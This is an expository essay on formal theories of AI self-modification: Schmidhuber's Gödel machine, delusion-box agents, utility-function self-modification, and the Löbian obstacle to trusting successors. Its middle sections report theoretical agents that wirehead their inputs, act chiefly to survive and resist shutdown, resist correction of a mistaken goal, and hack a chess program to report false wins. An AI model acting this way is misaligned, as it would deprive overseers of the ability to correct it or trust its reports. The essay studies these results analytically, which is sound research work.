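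These arguments justify trying to build systems whose workings can be explained, but they give little reason to expect success before somebody builds powerful systems another way. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that applications have often come before theory, and that their own early work might turn out to be irrelevant. MIRI's researchers later proved theorems about self-modification, but for idealised agents.

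### The route that developers took

Evolution did not produce the powerful systems that its critics feared. Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the best results in evolutionary computation and found that nobody was evolving nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He concluded that the problem required too much computation. Yudkowsky had also expected blind evolution to be wasteful. In his example, a mind has 1,000 units of computing power, and testing a change uses 10. The mind can use 990 units to devise one change, devise ten changes using 90 units each, or test 100 blind mutations. He argued that thinking before testing becomes more worthwhile as the component gets larger.

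Developers instead built neural networks and trained them by gradient descent. They choose the network's structure and a loss, L, which is a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. The computer then adjusts all the weights at once by the rule

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. For example, take a network with a single weight that multiplies its input by w, and suppose that the right output for the input 2 is 6. If w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the new weight is 1.8. The output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer and closer to 3.

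Knowing the slopes greatly reduces the search. In a network with a million weights, a random change mostly moves the weights in directions that have little effect on the loss. Typically only about a thousandth of its length (one divided by the square root of a million) lies along the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and half the time that part of the change increases the loss.

Gradient descent has no population or breeding, but like a genetic algorithm it improves a score without providing an explanation of why the result works. By the agenda's standard, developers understand the training procedure, because they know it is meant to reduce the loss and can use calculus to explain why it does. They don't understand the resulting network in the same way. They can read all of its weights, possibly billions of them, but have no accompanying explanation of why those values work. Yudkowsky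 and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

The worries about inspection and about goals therefore apply to these networks too, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had grouped neural networks with genetic algorithms from the start. The argument about compounding errors applies less directly. Training may take a million steps, but a program outside the network applies the same rule at each step, and the network does not choose its next version. The argument applies more directly when a trained network helps to write or approve its own successor.

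## The Gödel machine and other models of rational self-modification, 2003 to 2016

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

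### From the first program to the switch

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The initial problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one, deals with the outside world. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the software. In a robot that delivers parcels, for example, the solver would drive while the searcher looked for a provably better way to plan routes.

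To prove that a rewrite is useful, the machine needs an exact definition of its goal. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility u is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Under this definition, searching for proofs has a downside, because it takes time that the machine could have used to earn reward.

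The machine also needs axioms about itself and its surroundings, which its makers write into the initial program. The hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's memory. For example, one might state that the address of the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump. A reward axiom might add 3 to the total whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Other axioms cover the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the initial software itself, bit by bit. A program can contain a full description of itself because, as Schmidhuber points out, some programs can print their own code.

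The proof searcher runs small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that write proofs. The alternative, listing all possible proofs in order of length, would take exponentially longer for longer proofs. A proof technique can't write an invalid proof, because it can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains at that moment.

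Each technique w has a probability P(w), fixed in advance and higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, the search runs each technique for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps in phase 10 and 256 steps in phase 11. No technique can hold up the search by running forever, and any technique that can finish will eventually get enough time to do so.

A successful technique produces a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite, and a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

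u(run *switchprog* at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets a switch bit to 1, waits until just after t₁, and hands control to *switchprog*, which can rewrite the solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either, and this can be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

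### What "globally optimal" means here

Many methods of improvement get stuck because they accept a small gain that rules out a larger one. Schmidhuber argued that the Gödel machine avoids this because it compares each rewrite with continuing to search, which includes every better rewrite the present program might find later. His global optimality theorem applies to any formally specified utility function and assumes that the axioms are consistent. It states that whenever the machine switches after proving a target theorem, running that *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is that if waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

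That last step requires more than consistent axioms, because the machine can rely on its proof only if they are true of its hardware and environment, or at least don't lead to false target theorems. Suppose an axiom states that the memory never fails, but it fails once a month. The machine might then prove that it should delete its backup copies to save time. Schmidhuber recognised that physical hardware makes errors, and suggested that a realistic version would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. That version would still depend on someone specifying the probabilities correctly.

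The optimum also depends on the initial proof searcher and the time available. Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite that doubles the machine's reward, and another, not yet found, would multiply it by 100. If the searcher would need a thousand years to find the better one and the machine will last only a hundred, installing the first is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, even though a programmer who knew the second could do far better.

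Readers asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He replied that the utility of the first rewrite is measured over the rest of the machine's life, so it already takes account of every later rewrite. In his 1987 thesis he had stacked one level of improvement on top of another, whereas the Gödel machine uses a single proof to cover all levels. But that proof has to account for a long series of programs that nobody has written yet.

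The same rule protects the machine's goal. The machine would have to prove that a new utility function is better according to its present one before switching, even if the new one gives enormous rewards for doing nothing.

### Saving 1,000 people out of 7 billion

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call the machine's swap rule "meliorizing" because the machine looks for an improvement on what would otherwise happen. In their example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and kill 7 billion people, and the agent finds a plan that would save 1,000 of them. Since this is better than everyone dying, an agent that looked no further would adopt the plan, even if a little more thought would have produced a plan to save everybody.

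Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine would wait for a better plan, because it compares adopting the first plan with continuing to search. Let q be the chance that further searching finds a way to save everyone in time. Assume for simplicity that the machine must either adopt the first plan now or give it up. Waiting then saves 7 billion × q lives on average. If q is one in a million, that is 7,000 lives, so the machine should wait. Adopting the first plan is better only if q is below one in 7 million.

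This answers the charge of greed, but to adopt the plan, the machine must prove an upper limit on how well its own search would do. If it can't, it carries on as before, and the 1,000 may die with everybody else unless the initial solver happens to act on the plan.

The choice may be less stark in practice. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening, and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can easily prove that it should set off now and work out the details on the way. Similarly, the machine might start saving the 1,000 while it looked for a way to save the rest. The supermarket example uses a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so the machine can make any change it proves is no worse than carrying on.

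The right-hand side of the target theorem, the value of continuing to search, poses a further difficulty. It depends on later rewrites, which the machine will make because it has proved them useful. To conclude that they will in fact be useful, the machine must trust its own proofs, and Löb's theorem severely limits how far it can do so.

### When no proof turns up

Schmidhuber proved that his initial search is as fast as any particular proof technique, up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. Suppose proof techniques are written with ten possible instructions and the first useful technique is 20 instructions long, so its probability is 1 in 10²⁰. If it takes 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or over three million years at a billion steps a second.

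Schmidhuber criticised earlier methods for hiding such factors, which he thought were typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argued that a Gödel machine could remove its own by rewriting its proof searcher. But it has to use its original, slow searcher to find the proof for that first rewrite. He closed the paper by asking which theorems the makers of a practical machine should supply at the start so that the searcher would not have to prove them.

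Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine's initial solver spends a very long time preparing before acting. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. In a world this simple, it might also delete its proof searcher to save time.

Other useful rewrites have no proof in the machine's axioms, so the machine must ignore them. Schmidhuber was not worried, because he thought that humans could not do much in such cases either. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because people often adopt a new method after it works well in trials, long before anyone can prove that it is better. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" did the same. It periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each self-modification, and undid the modifications that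 failed the check. A Gödel machine can learn from trials too, but only if its axioms let it prove what the results imply about its future reward.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, worked on turning the design into a running program. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) presented work on the project at a conference, in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. The work was still going on when Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI interviewed Steunebrink in October 2013. In the interview, published as *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink said he was collaborating with MIRI.

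Steunebrink's main achievement was Sleight, a programming system whose programs can read and alter their own source code, variables, and list of unfinished function calls as they run. Most modern programming languages hide these internals because self-modifying code has proved so error-prone. He divided the computer's work into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two, which gave a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the underlying system.

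A program that inspects its own list of function calls changes the list by doing so, so Sleight normally pauses a process while other code inspects it. Schmidhuber's design has a similar safeguard. Before it records the contents of part of its memory as a theorem, it checks whether reading those contents would alter them.

Steunebrink believed that the problem of inspecting a running program at any time was solved. To prove things about itself, a program running on Sleight would need to contain a description of Sleight's rules, and he was still working on that description. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle and did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contains the prover. The project had produced an environment for running a Gödel machine, but he reported no machine that had proved a target theorem and rewritten itself.

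Steunebrink was pursuing more than one approach. He doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm" and then just wait for it to take off. He was also helping to develop AERA, a system meant to grow from a small starting program, and he thought people might have to raise such systems much like children, testing and correcting them regularly.

Some later systems use the name but do not require proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical tests.

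Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) return to the original design in a July preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. The program they construct simulates itself inside a virtual machine and modifies its own code. They claim that such programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine, in a sense based on the rewrites the programs make, and that Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee carries over.

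The claim is about these constructed programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that present language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because they have incomplete access to their own workings. In 2013, Steunebrink had already called access to one's own code the solved part of the problem. If the guarantee carries over, so do its conditions, including true axioms and a searcher that can find the proofs. The equivalence therefore gives little reason to think that a language model with better access to itself could prove that its changes were improvements. The preprint also lists among its results that improvement is undecidable in general.

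### Agents that can deceive themselves

Other researchers set proof aside and asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could change itself. They often started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers a vast range of possible environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but it helps separate what an agent would choose from what it has time to work out.

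Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added a "delusion box" to the model, which lets the agent alter its inputs in any way. They also made the agent's code part of the environment, so that the environment can read and overwrite it. They then compared four agents, which seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions, and knowledge, respectively.

The delusion box undermined every agent except the knowledge-seeker. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to show the highest reward at every step. One that judges success by its inputs can make them show that it has reached its goal, and one that seeks accurate predictions can feed itself an endless string of zeros. A knowledge-seeker has no use for the box because it learns nothing new about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

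Ring and Orseau also found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, which means keeping its code intact. Once the box guarantees the highest reward, the main remaining threat is a change to its code, so the agent has every reason to prevent one. Such an agent could be very hard to switch off. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected, but most people who build an agent want it to do something other than collect knowledge.

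### Which utility function judges the future

An agent that leaves its inputs alone might still change its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this argument holds for only some ways of calculating value.

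In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at every step, along with either the policy (the complete rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, and is multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for each step of delay.

Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves and is rewarded for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always equals 1. Suppose each game counts as one step, the agent wins half its games, and γ is 0.9. Continuing to play as before is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5. Suppose also that an agent with the new utility function would play at random and never win. The value of typing the command during the current game depends on how the agent calculates it.

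| Agent | How it values the future | Play on | Change the utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its present policy will continue | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its future self will act | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that gives every future game the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues proved that this change is optimal for such an agent in any environment. In the worst case, the agent would then act only to survive and keep receiving that score, much like the reward-seeker with the delusion box.

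The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't realise that the command will affect its play. It may make the change by accident, much as a Mars rover modifies itself when it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

The realistic agent refuses the modification. It counts half a win for the present game and none for later games, because its present utility function still values wins and its future self would not win any. An agent therefore keeps its goals if it foresees how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the resulting future by its present utility function. The ignorant agent fails the first condition, and the hedonistic agent fails the second. The Gödel machine's target theorem follows the realistic pattern, since it uses the present utility function to compare the futures with and without a modification.

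Everitt and colleagues proved the realistic case by induction. The proof starts with a policy that is optimal by the original utility function. If that policy installed a successor that would do worse in some situation that might arise, it could have gained more by keeping itself, so it would not have been optimal. The successor must therefore also be optimal, and the same argument applies to the successor's successor. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers every optimal policy and still permits harmless changes such as faster code. It does not cover situations that the agent's own choices would never lead to, so a successor might act badly in those.

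The theorem has some unwelcome consequences. If the designers make a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist correction. For example, a chess agent that values captured pieces will expect a corrected successor to capture fewer of them. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, because it judges future outcomes by its present function. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. And the theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened.

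The model also assumes that the agent knows how every available modification would change its behaviour. This is reasonable for the chess agent, which only has to see that the modification would make it stop trying to win, but much less so for a parent that builds a smarter successor, the case that the Vingean principle addresses.

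## The Löbian obstacle to trusting an equally strong successor, 2011 to 2013

The Gödel machine has to judge its later rewrites by proofs it hasn't found yet. A parent that hands over to a proof-based successor has the same problem, because the successor will find its proofs after the parent has gone. Yudkowsky raised the difficulty in a 2011 talk, and he and Herreshoff analyzed it in their 2013 draft on tiling agents. According to Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), they refined the results at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

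### A successor that must prove before it acts

Suppose an agent can write one number into each of two registers, which are small slots in a computer's memory. Its goal is for them to hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Wrong numbers incur a heavy penalty, but leaving the registers empty does no harm. The agent can set the registers itself or write a successor to do it.

The parent allows the successor to act only after it proves, in Peano arithmetic (PA), that the action will either reach the goal or leave the harmless default in place. Before entering 2 and 6, for example, it must prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. If it finds no proof for any pair, it does nothing.

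By reading the successor's code, the parent can confirm that nothing reaches the registers until a proof checker has approved it. The parent can therefore prove this:

For every pair (x, y) that the successor enters, PA proves that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.

But the parent also acts only on proofs, and what it needs to prove before it starts the successor is slightly different:

For every pair (x, y) that the successor enters, x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.

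Most people would go from "Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves X" to "X" without noticing, since they wouldn't use PA if they thought it proved falsehoods. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein, then a researcher at Bristol University, says the argument seems perfectly reasonable. The programmers trust the formal system they gave the agent, or they would have chosen another, so it is natural to ask why the agent shouldn't trust it too.

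To take this step formally, the parent needs the soundness schema for PA in a form that covers every pair of numbers at once. Suppose the parent also reasons in PA. For the pair (2, 6), it can easily prove "if PA proves that 2 × 6 = 12, then 2 × 6 = 12" by working out that 2 × 6 = 12.

The trouble comes from the wrong pairs, such as (3, 5). The parent must prove "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". Since 3 × 5 is 15, it must show that PA never proves that 3 × 5 = 12. PA proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. The parent would therefore have to prove in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

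Gödel's theorem is enough for actions that the parent can see are wrong. In a harder task, the parent may not know whether an action is safe, and those cases require a more general result.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had constructed a sentence that in effect states "I am not provable". In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, "I am provable", and whether it is in fact provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is. His answer followed from a theorem about any theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check:

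If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- Checking: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A computer can check a proof by calculation, and T can reproduce the calculation.
- Joining: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can put them together to get a proof of ψ.
- Nested checking: T proves □φ → □□φ. T contains enough arithmetic to show that checking always works.

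The proof also needs a self-referential sentence, L, which states "if I am provable, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers makes it possible to write such a sentence for any φ, and T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

L resembles an old puzzle in ordinary language, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, because that is what it says. But we have now shown exactly what the sentence claims, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. This argument normally fails in T because L is about provability rather than truth. If T proves □φ → φ, however, the argument works for φ.

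Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is part of what L means. |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Checking: T has just proved line 1, so it can prove that line 1 is provable. |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Joining: a proof of L would combine with the proof of line 1. |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Joining again: a proof of □L would then give a proof of φ. |
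| 5 | □L → □□L | Nested checking: if L has a proof, so does the statement that L has a proof. |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for. |
| 7 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption. |
| 8 | □L → φ | Follow line 6 with line 7. |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is exactly what L states. |
| 10 | □L | Checking: T has just proved L. |
| 11 | φ | Line 10 supplies the □L that line 8 asks for. |

The first six lines hold for every φ, true or false. Only line 7 turns "φ is provable" into "φ". If PA could prove "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12", these eleven lines would turn that proof into a proof that 3 × 5 = 12.

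So a parent that reasons in PA can prove a sentence's soundness statement only if it can already prove the sentence, in which case it doesn't need the soundness statement. The parent wanted to leave the actions it can't prove safe to the successor, but for those actions it has no basis for trusting the successor's proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

### How trust runs out

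The parent can approve the successor if the parent reasons in a stronger theory. One such theory is PA+1, which is PA with the soundness schema for PA added as axioms. A parent that uses PA+1 reads the successor's code, proves that the successor enters only settings already proved correct in PA, and concludes that every setting the successor enters is correct.

The new axioms cover proofs in PA, but not proofs that use the new axioms. Löb's theorem applies to PA+1 just as it does to PA, so an agent that uses PA+1 can't approve a successor that also uses PA+1. To approve one, the agent would need PA+2, which adds the soundness schema for PA+1.

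Suppose a parent starts with PA+2. It can approve a successor that uses PA+1, and that successor can approve a third agent that uses PA. The third agent can still set the registers, but it can't approve a fourth agent that uses PA. It could only approve one that uses a weaker arithmetic, such as one with only part of the principle of induction. The obstacle applies even to exact copies, so if the first agent wanted to move to a faster computer, it would have to give up some of its axioms.

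A programmer might try to avoid this by starting with infinitely many levels. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite ordinals. The first, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2, and eventually ω² and much larger ordinals. PA+ω combines the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and every later finite level.

An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but not one that also uses PA+ω, so it has to pick a finite level. If it picks level 1,000,000, the chain will reach PA after a million further handovers. An agent that starts at ω + 1 can approve a successor at ω, which then has to pick a finite level too. The programmer can make the chain as long as she likes, but it must end however high it starts, because every handover goes to a smaller ordinal and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

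### What a weaker theory can't prove

The descent matters because the stronger theories prove interesting results that the weaker ones can't. The standard example concerns sequences of numbers that the mathematician Reuben Goodstein described in 1944.

Take a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, writing any exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. Then move from 4 to 5, and so on.

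Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the next number is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the one after that is 4 − 1 = 3. Nothing is left to replace, so the sequence then falls to 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. This is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so the next is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41. Then come 60 and 83, and the numbers keep growing for an extremely long time. But the sequence eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

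Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω throughout, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't affect these ordinals, because ω has already replaced the base, but subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals can't decrease forever, which is also what limits the chain of successors. The sequence must therefore stop, and it can only stop at 0.

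For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. But in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove the general statement that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. PA+1 can prove it in two steps. It first proves that, for every n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n reaches 0. It then uses the soundness schema to conclude that, for every n, the sequence does reach 0.

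This could affect what an agent is willing to do. Suppose the only way to set the registers is through a program that first runs a Goodstein sequence, starting from a number a stranger will choose later, and that the penalty applies if the program never finishes. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the program will always finish, but a successor that uses PA can't, so the successor leaves the registers empty.

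This case is contrived. Ordinary engineering rarely needs arithmetic beyond PA, and two agents at levels 1,000 and 999 would almost always make the same decisions. A programmer could also start the chain at level 10¹⁰⁰, which is more levels than any realistic series of modifications would use. The descent therefore doesn't look like a serious practical limit.

The obstacle is stranger as a fact about reasoning, because the parent must refuse to build a successor with the same axioms even though it has no evidence that the successor would be any less reliable than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that they can avoid the obstacle "by technical methods", but that these only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

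### Three principles that together cause the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted self-modifying agents to satisfy the Vingean principle and two others. Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve a successor of its own design, which should be able to approve a similar successor in turn. Under the naturalistic principle, an agent should judge changes to itself by the same rule as any other action in the world. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from satisfying all three in the most straightforward way, but dropping any one of them removes the difficulty.

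Without the Vingean principle, the parent can predict that the successor will enter 2 and 6. It can then check the sum and product itself, so it needs no soundness schema. But the parent has then done the successor's work and could have set the registers itself.

A parent that doesn't need tiling can use PA+1 and approve a successor that uses PA. This is adequate if the successor sets the registers and then stops, but it is not much use to an agent that expects to improve itself many times.

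Giving up the naturalistic principle allows a neater way around the Löbian obstacle. The agent follows a two-part rule. Before acting on the outside world, such as by setting the registers, it must prove that the action will reach the goal or do no harm. Before changing its own program, it only has to prove that the changed program will take no action without first proving that the action satisfies this same rule.

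A parent that uses PA can now approve a successor that also uses PA. It reads the new code and confirms that the proof checker is still in control, which is all the rule requires. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on forever, with no agent needing a stronger theory. An outside observer who believes PA can also see that none of these agents will set the registers wrongly, because every setting comes with a PA proof that it is right. The agents themselves never draw that conclusion, and only confirm that their successors will keep looking for proofs.

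The rule requires somebody to define where the agent ends and the world begins. If the agent plugs in a second processor, it is unclear which part of the rule applies. If it writes its successor on another computer, that seems to be an outside action, and the obstacle returns. The agent might also get around a ban on an internal change by building a machine that makes the change from outside. The rule for internal changes also ignores their other effects. It would allow a change that made the processor overheat and start a fire, provided the new program still looked for proofs before acting.

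It is tempting to merge the two parts into a single rule that needs no boundary. For example, we could call an action acceptable if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable:

acceptable(b) ↔ safe(b) or □acceptable(b)

This rule permits everything. Let b be the action of entering 3 and 5. By the definition, if the agent can prove that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable. The agent can prove this statement, which has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that b is acceptable, and it enters 3 and 5. Henkin's sentence is provable for the same reason.

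### Whether proofs are the right tool

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI. Most learning programs do not reason about whether their future conclusions will be true, so Löb's theorem does not obstruct them. In a comment under his announcement, Yudkowsky added that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would by default no longer have the problem. He said it was neither obvious nor certain that working on it would bring such a system closer.

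He also admitted that the draft was very far from describing a realistic AI. Its logic suits the inside of a computer chip, where each bit is either 0 or 1, much better than it suits the world outside. He defended the draft with the same comparison to computer chess that Soares and Fallenstein would use the following year, but conceded that the comparison might not hold for self-modification.

One reader replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The reader thought it better to wait until people could see what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile to spread careful reasoning and concern for global welfare. Yudkowsky answered that a definite model lets people say exactly what is wrong with it, and that he would count it as a success if somebody listed five important properties his tiling agents lacked.

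This is a good defence of using simple models, but it doesn't make this particular model more likely to resemble a real system. The reader's doubts about that resemblance have proved fairly well founded, since developers went on to build trained neural networks that don't act on formal proofs.

#### A billion rewrites

The argument for proofs is that an agent would modify itself many times, and one bad modification could do a lot of damage. Yudkowsky had in mind changes to especially sensitive code, such as the parts that represent or interpret the agent's goal, made while the agent is still rewriting itself inside a predictable computer. He thought an average score on test problems, like the one a genetic algorithm uses, was not good enough for these changes.

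In her interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein said she wanted an agent to have the same goals after billions of rewrites. By her rough calculation, a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give the agent a 99% chance of surviving a billion of them. Random testing could hardly establish a risk that low, and Fallenstein argued that it would test the wrong thing anyway. People would want to know how an early rewrite will turn out once the agent is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and they can't simulate that without comparable resources.

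She recognised that proofs describe ideal computers, whereas in a real one a cosmic ray can flip a bit. She suggested proving that the program would behave correctly on an ideal computer, then using error correction and probability to show that a real computer is very likely to do the same.

Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, said that he would try martingales, a tool from probability theory, before logic. A martingale is a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose that an agent's overall risk of losing its goal starts at 1% and changes a little with every rewrite as the agent learns more, without rising on average. The chance that this risk ever reaches 100% is then at most 1%, even after a trillion rewrites. The failures are concentrated in a few of the possible histories, and the rest have none.

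Fallenstein accepted that Steinhardt's method was more flexible than a fixed limit on the risk from each rewrite, but replied that the agent would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. The method doesn't remove that need, because somebody has to show that the risk doesn't rise on average. It does show, however, that a long series of rewrites needn't be hopeless just because each one involves some chance.

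#### People manage without proofs

A natural objection is that people change their minds all their lives, and often keep their main goals, without proving anything in PA. Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein what she would say to someone who felt sure he could modify himself many times and keep his goals, if he had enough time to think about each change.

She thought he was underestimating the problem. People can't yet redesign their brains, so the changes they make are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and she expected a self-improving AI to go further than that. A person may stop being a committed environmentalist, but nobody becomes a "triangularist" who feels a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. An agent that altered its basic design might acquire goals as alien as that. Muehlhauser added that people's values change quite often. His own move from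 fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific worldview greatly changed how he handled evidence but, as far as anyone knows, did not change his brain's core algorithms.

Fallenstein allowed that a careful person might succeed in modifying himself many times. But she thought he would need the same extreme confidence in each step, and would get it by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

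Her reply works well against the claim that ordinary human experience shows the problem to be easy. People have never made a billion changes to their own design, so they haven't shown that informal reasoning is reliable enough for that. Her reply is less convincing as an argument that proofs are necessary. She called formal verification the one known way to get such confidence about situations nobody can simulate, but an undiscovered method might also work.

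#### Choosing successors that are easy to check

The parent can also avoid the obstacle by building a successor simple enough to analyse in detail. For the registers, it could write a program that adds and multiplies pairs of numbers, and enters a pair only if the sum is 8 and the product is 12. A parent that uses PA can prove that this program works, because the program relies on calculation rather than proofs. Software engineers can check much larger programs in a similar way, by dividing all of a program's possible states into a manageable number of groups and confirming that no permitted step leads from a safe group to an unsafe one.

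This may be enough for one handover, or even several, but the problem becomes harder as the agents improve. The millionth agent in a chain may use design principles that the parent doesn't know and couldn't understand. Its code doesn't exist yet, so the parent can't analyse it and has to argue that each agent will approve only safe successors because each will demand a proof. This again requires the parent to infer that a successor is safe from the fact that an agent has proved it safe.

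The Löbian obstacle makes a parent agent refuse a copy of itself. Rice's theorem is sometimes mistaken for the source of the difficulty of trusting a successor, but it is less of a problem because the parent can work around it by refusing the programs it can't judge.

Muehlhauser also worried that formal verification takes a great deal of computation and many hours of human work to write an exact specification of what the program should do. Engineers therefore usually verify only small parts of critical software, such as flight controls. Fallenstein expected a future AI to prove theorems about all of its parts, because it wouldn't get bored with long chains of routine steps and its designers might be able to give it intuitions about code that translate easily into formal proofs.

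Some of these theorems would be modest. For an image-recognition routine, the agent might prove only that the routine always finishes within a certain number of steps, because it can recover from an occasional misread picture. Fallenstein did not think the agent should take such chances with the code that checks future rewrites. Her forecast is hard to assess, because it concerns systems nobody has designed. It also fits poorly with present neural networks, whose makers usually can't specify exactly what the network should do, let alone prove that it does it.

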